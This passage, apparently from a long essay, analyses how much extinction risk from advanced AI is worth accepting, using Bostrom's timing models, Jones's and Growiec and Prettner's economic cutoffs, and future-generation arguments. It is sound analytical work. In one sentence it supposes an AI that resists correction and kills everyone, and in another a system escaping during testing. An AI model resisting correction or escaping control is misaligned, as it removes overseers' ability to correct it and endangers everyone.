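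Exceptions also need watching. A few may be justified, but if regulators regularly approve technologies above 10% because the benefits look large enough, they have returned to case-by-case calculation, and companies will write their applications to emphasize benefits.

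## Counting the lives the technology could save

The benefit rule favours technologies that might save billions of lives, but it does not specify how many lives would justify a given risk, which has to be calculated. The technology in the running example would prevent 30 million deaths a year, and most experts think there is a 12% chance that it would kill all 8 billion people. If it works, it would prevent a billion deaths in about 33 years and two billion in about 67, so the benefit rule and the ten-percent rule both apply to it.

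### Now, later or never

A 12% risk of killing all 8 billion people means 960 million expected deaths. The technology has an 88% chance of working, and if it works it saves 30 million lives a year, so it saves 26.4 million a year in expectation. At that rate, the lives saved match the expected deaths after about 36 years. A regulator who compares building now with never building will therefore find that building saves lives on balance only if they look more than about 36 years ahead.

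The company could also build later. Suppose five years of safety research would halve the risk to 6%. The delay avoids 480 million expected deaths and forgoes five years of benefits, or about 132 million lives. It also has a smaller advantage, because a technology with a 94% chance of working saves 28.2 million lives a year in expectation instead of 26.4 million. Over 50 years, the choices compare as follows:

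| | Build now | Build in five years | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from extinction | 960 million | 480 million | 0 |
| Expected lives saved | 1,320 million | 1,269 million | 0 |
| Balance | +360 million | +789 million | 0 |

If the only alternative is never building the technology, the regulator should approve it today, at least on a 50-year view. If the company could also build it in five years, the regulator should make it wait, even though the technology and the experts' estimates are the same.

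The ten-percent rule also makes the company wait, since it blocks the technology at 12% and no longer applies at 6%. But it would also block the company if safety research were making no progress, and then 26.4 million lives would be lost for each year of waiting without any reduction in risk. By this count, halving the risk justifies a wait of about 18 years, because 6% of 8 billion is 480 million lives, and 480 million divided by 26.4 million is about 18. The wait could be slightly longer if the count includes the better odds of success. One extra year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about a third of a percentage point, because a third of a percent of 8 billion is roughly 26.4 million.

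### Lives and years of life

Counting lives ignores whether a person would otherwise have lived another month or another 80 years. Extinction would kill infants and young adults along with everyone else, while most people who die of disease are old. A medical technology also only postpones deaths, so a person it saves from cancer at 70 and from a heart attack at 75 counts as two lives saved.

Counting years of life can change the answer completely. If people have 40 years left on average, 960 million expected deaths cost 38.4 billion years of life. How soon the technology makes up for this depends on how long people live after it saves them:

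| Extra years per death prevented | Years gained per year, in expectation | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 264 million | 145 years |
| 40 | 1.06 billion | 36 years |
| 1,000 | 26.4 billion | 1.5 years |

On the person-affecting view, a technology that extends lives by only ten years never breaks even, because nearly everyone now alive will be dead in 145 years. If it extends lives by a thousand years, it breaks even almost at once. The case for accepting a large risk of extinction therefore depends much more on how far the technology could extend life than on how many deaths it prevents in its first few years.

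### Risky surgery

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is the most detailed attempt at this calculation for AI. He answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, which is why he compares building superintelligence to having heart surgery. A heart patient also has to decide when to have the operation, and may wait if a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Whether the comparison is fair when most of the patients have not consented is a separate question.

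He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person another 40 years. He then supposes that superintelligence produces medicine that keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

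(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the cutoff would fall to 33%.

The general formula also allows for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. The formula gives these cutoffs:

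| Average years left after launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The technology in the running example would prevent about half of all deaths. If it halved everyone's yearly chance of dying, m₁/m₀ would be one half and the cutoff would be 50%, so a 12% risk would be well below it. Both cutoffs are far above 10%. The economist Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk from AI if it lowers mortality.

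The 1,400 years can have a large effect even if they are unlikely. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a successful launch brings such long lives, and that otherwise people live for 40 more years. The average is then 176 years, and the cutoff is still 77%. Most of that average comes from an outcome that probably won't happen, which is one reason to hesitate before acting on it.

### How long to wait

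Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Before the launch, everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, and after a successful launch the chance is 1 in 1,400. Safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction every year, so at 10% a year a risk of 50% falls to 45%, then 40.5%, and so on. For a launch after t years, a person's expected remaining years are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

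The first part is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here k is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. If safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to p*. Launching immediately would give people 700 expected years, waiting would give them about 910, and never launching would give them 40. A 50% risk is far below the first test's limit of 97%, but under the timing model it is still better to wait nearly a decade.

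These are some of the waiting times the model recommends:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

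Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress cuts the risk by 1% a year, a 50% risk drops by only half a percentage point in the first year, while 2.5% of people die. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, a 50% risk falls to 5% after one year and to about 1% after 1.7 years, which leaves little to gain from waiting longer. The best launch date in the model is latest at rates in between, when each year brings a worthwhile improvement but the risk stays high for a long time. With no progress, the best choice under the model is to launch at once unless the risk is above 97%, in which case it is never to launch.

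Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, where a reader worried that the launch date would never arrive, because a new calculation each year would recommend the same wait again. This doesn't happen in the model, where after one year a 50% risk has fallen to 45% and the recommended wait has shrunk from 9.4 years to 8.4. But Bostrom sees a similar danger in practice. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to postpone the launch.

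A more serious problem is that the model assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 people per year. In a world of 8 billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year. The real figure is about 62 million, because most people alive today are still far from old age. The model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be.

The model's overestimate of early deaths is enough to reverse its advice for a risk of 12% that halves in five years. The formula puts the threshold p* at about 15%, so the model recommends launching immediately. In the model, 200 million people die in the first year of waiting. An immediate launch would have an 88% chance of saving them, so waiting loses an expected 176 million lives. Safety work during that year lowers the risk from 12% to about 10.4%, which saves an expected 124 million lives or so. With the real number of deaths, waiting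 loses only about 55 million lives, so it is better than launching immediately. Putting today's death rate into the formula lowers p* to about 5%. The correction matters less for long waits, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

People may care less about a year of life the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 more years of life are worth about 33 years now, and 40 more years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then drops from 97% to about 44%. When safety progress is slow, the same discount rate also greatly affects when to launch. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's recommended wait rises from nothing to 29 years.

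A better life after the launch shortens the wait. If it is twice as good as life now, the wait for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year drops from 11.3 years to 6.7, at the same 3% discount rate. But this effect is limited, because a better future also gives people more reason to make sure they reach it. Under these assumptions, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%.

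Bostrom also accounts for how most people value ten extra years more if they would otherwise live for 30 years than if they would otherwise live for 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Adding this to the adjustments for discounting and a better life lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 for the same starting risk of 50%. The risk at launch is then 20.6%, about twice what the ten-percent rule allows. If safety work instead halves the risk every year, the launch happens after 3.6 years at a risk of 4.2%. Whether this version of the model fits the ten-percent rule therefore depends mostly on how fast safety research progresses.

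People who are old or ill have more reason to hurry because they may not survive a long delay, as do people who are poor or miserable, because they have less to lose. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should therefore generally prefer an earlier launch than someone who weighs everyone's interests equally. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, even though those countries have younger populations.

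One objection is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. If so, a launch offers little to the old and could take decades from the young, which is a reason to wait. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. This is good evidence that many very old people want to go on living, but the study didn't ask whether they would risk other people's lives to do so.

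### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a finished system, because they can then test it and use its abilities to help with the work. He expects progress to slow again after they solve the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, a system is ready now, and safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers it to about 10.5%. If it starts at 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years, which lowers it to about 32%.

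In another scenario, the system is 20 years away and the risk starts at 50%. If people could speed up development as much as they liked, the optimal plan in the model would be to skip the 20 years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning develop the system quickly, then be ready to slow down before deploying it widely. He does not treat it as a firm policy recommendation, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

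People can also use tests to decide when to stop waiting. In another version of the model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait by a year and a half and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait by about two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

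If most experts put the risk of superintelligence above 10%, the ten-percent rule would conflict with this approach, because companies would have to stop before reaching the stage at which Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress. But his model assumes that all the danger comes at launch. If a finished system could escape during testing or be stolen, the pause would be dangerous too, and there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

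### What the average hides

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out that the simple model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader thought that nearly everyone would find the second option horrible, and that the first was worse for anyone who cared even slightly about humanity's survival, since the 3% who survive in the second could have descendants.

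Bostrom replied that he did not mean to call a 97% risk "acceptable", only to show that, under the model's assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below that level. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, and that some egalitarians would object to the lottery because its results are so unequal. His first answer is fair, but it means nobody can cite the 97% figure as permission to build. His second relies on moral distinctions that the calculation leaves out.

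Another reader asked why everyone should expect to get the longer life. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. But at a 12% risk, the average would favour a launch even if only 1 person in 250 got the 1,400 years and the other 249 bore the same risk of death for no gain. The timing paper sets aside most questions about who would benefit, though it acknowledges that people in the country that leads AI development might gain more than others.

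Even if everyone would benefit equally, people of different ages have different reasons to wait. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a yearly chance of dying as low as the one Bostrom expects after a successful launch. A short delay adds almost nothing to this person's risk of death, so even slow safety progress is worth waiting for, unless life after the launch would be much better. Suppose the risk of extinction from launching is 12% now and would halve in five years. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year should prefer to launch at once, because waiting a year would reduce the extinction risk by less than two percentage points. No launch date is best for both people, and a calculation that uses a single average death rate doesn't show this.

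### Living longer without superintelligence

DaystarEld, a LessWrong user, objects that the paper models safety research in great detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will greatly extend life in the next 20 to 40 years. DaystarEld thinks the paper therefore reflects the outlook of someone over 60 with cancer and no family more than that of people now alive in general.

Bostrom does consider the arrival of such medicine. In the scenario where a system is ready now and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if people's chance of dying falls to 1 in 1,400 a year before any launch. With a lower discount rate, it grows to 14.9 years. He also suggests that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when it would be much safer. But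 as DaystarEld complains, he does not say how likely any of this is.

The omission matters to the choice between launching now and never launching only if people now alive have a fairly high chance of getting 1,400 years without superintelligence. If that chance is 10%, never launching is worth 176 expected years instead of 40, and the cutoff falls from 97% to 87%. If it is 50%, the cutoff falls to 49%. The omission matters more for timing, because people who expect medicine to keep them alive lose less by waiting for a safer system.

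Another user, quetzal_rainbow, argued that the same reasoning supports cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. A failed attempt at cryonics does not kill everyone else. Bostrom still gave no numbers, but he agreed that progress in either cryonics or longevity medicine would be a reason to launch later. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He thinks longevity medicine is easier to spread. Its progress has been slow, but he hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That would be a reason to pause late, once AI is useful for medical research.

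### What people want besides long lives

Very few people sign up for cryonics, which suggests that many value extra centuries less than the model assumes, though they may simply doubt that it works. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström guesses that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would find the question absurd. He cites no survey, but his guess fits the way most people would treat the coin toss. He also objects that the paper counts only people now alive and hardly considers their preferences beyond their own well-being. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a 95% risk of death on people for the sake of a longer life they did not ask for, even if someone argues that they misunderstand their own interests.

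Jan Kulveit made a similar point in reply to Bostrom's post. He argued that a count of life-years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world not to end and for a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that caring about children is a reason to launch later, but caring about elderly parents is a reason to launch sooner, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world better. He accepted that the wish for humanity to continue needs a separate analysis, which he had left for later work.

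The two sides also disagree about why the paper considers only existing people. Häggström calls this restriction a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as merely the result of a calculation. Bostrom told Kulveit that he sees the person-affecting view as possibly one part of a more plausible view, not the whole truth, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also conceded that people might quote the paper selectively, as Kulveit feared.

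One reply applied the same method to earlier generations. If people in the Middle Ages had been offered a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction, the gamble would have been worth 70 expected years, more than the 40 or fewer they had left. The simple model implies that they should have accepted, in which case most likely nobody alive today would have been born.

An earlier model, in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), considered the interests of humanity as a whole. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to take, and found that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept even more risk.

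Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the recommended wait. A reader of Bostrom's paper reran his basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. They would still expect to live for about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

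## Economic models of how much extinction risk is worth taking

Bostrom's cutoffs depend mainly on how many years of life a technology could add. The technology might also make people much richer, and economists have standard methods for comparing extra wealth with a risk of death. They use these to calculate a cutoff, the extinction probability at which building the technology and not building it are equally good. Their published cutoffs for AI range from about one in a million to 99%, and a few assumptions account for nearly all of that range.

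### What extra wealth is worth

An extra $1,000 a year matters far more to someone who lives on $2,000 than to someone who lives on $200,000. Economists use a number called gamma (γ) to describe how fast an extra dollar loses value as a person's consumption (the goods and services they use) goes up. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Gamma also measures aversion to risk, because people who would get little out of more money have little reason to gamble for it.

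The usual formula for the utility of a year with consumption c is:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 1, the second term becomes the natural logarithm of c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility never rises above ū.

The constant ū sets the value of being alive at all. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) sets the utility of being dead at zero and calculates ū from a common US estimate that a life is worth $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, this comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumes. If today's consumption counts as 1 and γ is 2, a year of life is worth 6 now and could never be worth more than 7, however much consumption grew. If γ is 1, there is no ceiling, but consumption would have to rise 55-fold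 to lift the value of a year from 6 to 10.

### A cutoff for AI

Jones imagines a single decision about whether to use advanced AI. With probability δ it kills everyone immediately. Otherwise it is safe from then on and makes the economy grow faster. Let U₀ be total welfare without AI, and U_AI total welfare if AI works. Extinction counts as zero, so the expected welfare from going ahead is (1 − δ) × U_AI, and going ahead is better when:

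δ < 1 − U₀ / U_AI

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or, in an extreme case, becomes infinite straight away. AI might also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200. The final version of the paper came out in 2024 in the journal American Economic Review: Insights. The working paper gives these cutoffs:

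| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The infinite-wealth cutoff for a γ of 2 is simple enough to work out by hand. After allowing for births, Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. Since 1% of people also die each year, each year counts about 2% less than the one before.

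1. With infinite wealth, every year of life is worth 7, so the total is 7 / 0.02 = 350.
2. Without AI, a year is worth 6 today, which is 1 below the ceiling. Ordinary growth shrinks this gap by 2% a year on top of the 2% discount, so the gap adds up to 1 / 0.04 = 25.
3. Welfare without AI is therefore 350 − 25 = 325, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or about 7.1%.

Multiplying one seventh by one half gives the same answer, about 7%. The value of a year of life today is one seventh below its ceiling, and only half of that shortfall counts as a gain from infinite wealth, because ordinary growth would make up the other half anyway. At this level of risk aversion, people should turn down limitless wealth for everyone if it comes with a 10% chance of extinction.

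Jones assumed growth of 10% a year, five times the normal American rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that large gains will not come until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that now slow all the others. The dangers may come sooner because of the same dependence, since someone who uses AI to damage one vital part of the economy can do great harm. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) draws the conclusion in its title from Jones's essay. If growth stayed at 2% for 20 years and then jumped to 10%, the cutoff for a γ of 2 would fall from 4.9% to just over 2%.

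### A risk that builds up over time

Jones also has a simpler model, in which each year of running the AI makes everyone 10% richer and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should stop once a year of life is worth more than 10 times a year's consumption, where 10 is the growth rate divided by the risk. With a γ of 1, they should keep going for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of 33%. With a γ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

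If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, even with a γ of 1. At that γ, an error of that size in the experts' estimates would be enough to change the acceptable risk of extinction from 33% to zero.

In Jones's model, the economy stops growing when people switch the AI off. Houlden's extension, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, lets ordinary growth of 2% a year continue, which weakens the case for taking large risks. In the example that changes most, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another the AI is no longer worth starting.

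Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises the value of the future by as much as 3.3% when γ and the discount rate are low, but reduces it slightly in most other cases because it postpones the growth.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, replaces the one-time cutoff with a cap on the risk in any month. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a cap of 1% a month for each company. A company that ran that risk for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is more than Salamon's 10%.

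### Why longer lives move the cutoff so much

With a γ of 2, growth can raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, but every extra year is worth at least 6. If AI halved the death rate without increasing growth, the cutoff under Jones's formula would be about 26%, compared with 7.1% for infinite wealth without longer lives. In slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. Rich people benefit more from extra years in which to enjoy what they have.

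Longer lives also offset extinction risk directly. For a person who cares only about surviving, dying of cancer is as bad as dying because of AI, so only the total risk of death matters. The gain in life expectancy need not be large. With 10% growth and a γ of 2, the cutoff reaches 10% once AI raises life expectancy from 100 years to about 112. With a γ of 3, life expectancy must rise to about 120 years.

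These cutoffs, like Bostrom's, fall if people could live longer without the dangerous technology. Jones suggests that one way to reduce the risk is to concentrate on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research. If narrow AI alone would halve the death rate, the cutoff for the dangerous version would drop from 29% to about 4%. A company that defends a large risk by pointing to cures therefore has to show that nobody could find them more safely.

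### Giving the future more weight

Lower discounting has opposite effects on the two kinds of benefit. Jones reduces the discount rate until, without AI, each year counts for only 0.55% less than the one before. With a γ of 2, the cutoff for infinite wealth alone then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. More of the future's value now lies in distant years, when ordinary growth would have made people rich anyway, so AI adds less and extinction destroys more. This cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does.

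If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so with fewer deaths the population grows faster forever. Each future year then counts for only 0.05% less than the one before, and the future with AI becomes about 11 times as valuable as the future without it.

Jones describes a world with the same number of births every year to show that the result does not depend on endless population growth. Doubling the length of people's lives doubles the population and total welfare, so people should accept a risk of up to 50%. But this example still depends on twice as many people being alive. If families responded to longer lives by having half as many children, the population and total welfare would stay the same, and the cutoff from longer lives would be zero. The 91% therefore mostly reflects the value of extra people. The 29% in the main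 table does not depend on extra people, because a selfish person who discounted their own future by 1% a year would get the same figure.

In a LessWrong discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, one commenter objected that Jones's paper greatly overrates risky options because it ignores the immense future that people, including digital ones, might have across the universe.

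### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* uses the same kind of formula but gets far lower numbers. In its model, a benevolent planner, an imaginary ruler who wants the greatest welfare for humanity, decides whether to go ahead with AI. The main scenario uses a γ of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and a discount rate of 3%, and assumes that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner then goes ahead only if the one-off risk is below 0.28%. With a γ of 1 the cutoff is 45%, and with a γ of 2 it is about 0.001%.

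The analysis also covers dangers that arrive later. If AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, the planner would build it only if humanity had at least 196 years left. If the AI might start out with good aims but later resist correction and kill everyone after 50 years, the planner would tolerate about a 1.2% chance of this happening. If the yearly danger kept rising as people grew richer, the planner would never build it.

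Growiec and Prettner are more cautious partly because AI does not lengthen lives in their main scenario. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even without longer lives, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 10.3% when γ is 1.5 and growth is 10%. With Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates, the cutoff rises to about 16%.

The rest of the difference comes from the consumption level at which each model sets utility to zero. Jones sets it using the price Americans put on their lives, which makes a year of life today worth 75% of the maximum when γ is 1.5. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the lowest consumption on which a person can survive. Their published cutoffs are consistent with people already consuming about 47,000 times that minimum, which puts utility at 99.5% of the maximum and leaves very little for AI to add.

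For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, this would put the minimum at less than one dollar a year, which nobody can live on. If the minimum were $2 a day and everything else stayed the same, the cutoff would rise from 0.28% to about 8%. A cutoff of 8% is still below the ten-percent line, but it would no longer support the conclusion that AI must be almost perfectly safe before anyone builds it.

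### Paying to lower the risk

Cutoffs like these compare building the technology only with never building it, so a risk below the cutoff may still be worth reducing before building. Economists can use the same models to work out how much people would pay to reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner calculate that their planner would give up 87.5% of humanity's consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They use a γ of 1 because at higher values the planner would give up almost everything. Consumption in their scenario grows by 30% a year, so even after this sacrifice it would return to today's level in about seven years. If the risk were 1% now and another 1% in 50 years, the planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption.

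These amounts are the most the planner would pay for complete safety, which no available measure provides. Jones starts from the same $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

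Jones then allows for the possibility that spending to reduce the risk achieves little. In the basic version of his model, spending an entire year's output lowers a 1% risk only to 0.75%. He ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk and the effectiveness of spending, giving no weight to future generations. The best amount to spend averaged 8% of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. When the risk could be anything up to 10%, the average rose to 21%.

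### Everyone's risk and each person's risk

Jones's model, like Bostrom's simple model, treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's own risk is 10% either way. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference, and that accounting for it could lower the cutoffs.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain the difference through births. In a world of 8 billion, the death of 800 million people would be the worst disaster in history, but 7.2 billion would remain. At 1% annual growth, the population would recover in about 11 years, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to rebuild it. Someone who cares about their descendants can therefore expect children to carry on after an ordinary death, but not after extinction.

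They conclude from this that people who come to believe extinction is likely have less reason to plan for the distant future, and so may invest less in preventing it. This doesn't apply to measures that people trust to lower the danger, since those would also restore their reason to plan ahead.

A simple way to include the extra loss is to give extinction a negative value. If that value is as far below zero as the value of the whole future without AI is above it, Jones's 29% cutoff (for a γ of 2, with 10% growth and half the deaths) falls to 17%. For the cutoff to fall to 10%, extinction would have to be about 2.7 times as far below zero. People who value humanity's survival that highly can accept everything else in the model and still support the ten-percent rule.

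Setting the utility of extinction at zero can also make extinction rank above being alive. This happens when γ is above 1 and the model has no constant like ū, because every possible life then has negative utility. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) deliberately uses this odd scale because it works against the paper's own conclusion that households may want to block AI.

### One planner for eight billion people

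That conclusion also challenges the assumption that one planner can decide for everybody. In *Hedging the Singularity*, successful AI creates more than enough wealth for the winners to compensate the losers. But if nobody pays the compensation, and households cannot buy shares in the companies that profit, those households may be better off without AI. A planner who looks only at average consumption would miss this.

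Even if AI made everyone richer at the same rate, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. By Jones's formula, with a γ of 2 and no change in life expectancy, the cutoff is 4.9% for the average American, 10% for someone who consumes half as much, and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice as much. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they have reason to accept a larger risk if the growth reaches them.

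Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the choice, and think these people's careers suggest exceptionally little fear of existential risk. If such a person has a γ of 1 and the public has a γ of 1.5, the same model gives a cutoff of 45% for that person and 0.28% for the public. Rivalry makes the problem worse. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competing developers keep racing even as their shared risk rises.

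These models also leave out part of what makes a life good. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) considers such models indispensable but argues that consumption, total utility and survival leave most of the content of a good life unspecified. Someone who expected AI to take away meaningful work or political freedom would want a lower cutoff, and someone who expected it to end drudgery would want a higher one.

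### When ten percent is too strict or too lax

For a technology that only makes people richer, a 10% threshold is too lax if γ is 2 or 3, about right if γ is 1.5, and too strict if γ is close to 1. Few people would defend a γ of 1 in this setting, since it implies that infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

For a technology that greatly extends life, the line is too strict at every γ in Jones's table. The technology in the running example would prevent about half of all deaths, so even with no effect on growth, its cutoff at a γ of 2 would be about 26%, well above its 12% risk. Someone who accepts the model but still wants to forbid the technology has to argue that safer research could save many of the same lives, that waiting would make the technology safer, or that human extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

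## Future generations and the risk of never building

On the impersonal view, which counts possible future lives in full, the case for a ban seems overwhelming at a risk of 12%, or even 1%. But the same view leads to a serious objection to a ban, since humanity could lose much of its future by never lifting it.

### Why waiting looks cheap

Bostrom begins *Astronomical Waste* with what looks like an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster.

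A utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible might conclude that nothing matters more than speed. Bostrom concludes that safety matters more. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, but Bostrom meant the loss from delay.)

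In the running example, five years of safety research would halve the 12% risk. By Bostrom's reasoning, that reduction of six percentage points would justify waiting some 60 million years. Deaths during the wait hardly affect this calculation, although they dominate the one based on the person-affecting view. The argument holds if value adds up across people and does not shrink quickly with time, but it fails at the discount rates economists commonly use.

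Bostrom later condensed this conclusion into a rule of thumb called maxipok. Under this rule, people acting for the good of everyone, present and future, should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so a 1% risk would be too high if waiting offered better odds, and a 50% risk would be acceptable if every alternative were worse.

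### When the pause is the catastrophe

One of Salamon's readers used maxipok to argue against the ten-percent rule. The reader argued that a permanent pause in AI would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would limit humanity's potential forever. On this view, pausing would make no sense if the pause were more likely to become permanent than AI was to cause a catastrophe.

The reader's second point was about background risk, the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from everything else, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. If background risk is greater than the yearly fall in AI risk, waiting makes no sense even if the pause is certain to end. The reader concluded that a risk of about 10% might justify stronger regulation but not a ban.

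A single test can cover both points. Let r₀ be the risk of building now, r₁ the risk of building after a pause of n years, b the yearly background risk, and q the chance that the pause becomes permanent. Suppose that a permanent pause is as bad as extinction, and that the technology ends the background risk if it works. Pausing then gives the better chance of an OK outcome when:

(1 − q) × (1 − b)^n × (1 − r₁) > 1 − r₀

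In the running example, r₀ is 12% and r₁ is 6% after five years. Suppose that background risk is 0.1% a year.

1. Building now has an 88% chance of an OK outcome.
2. The chance of surviving five years of background risk is 0.999^5, or about 99.5%.
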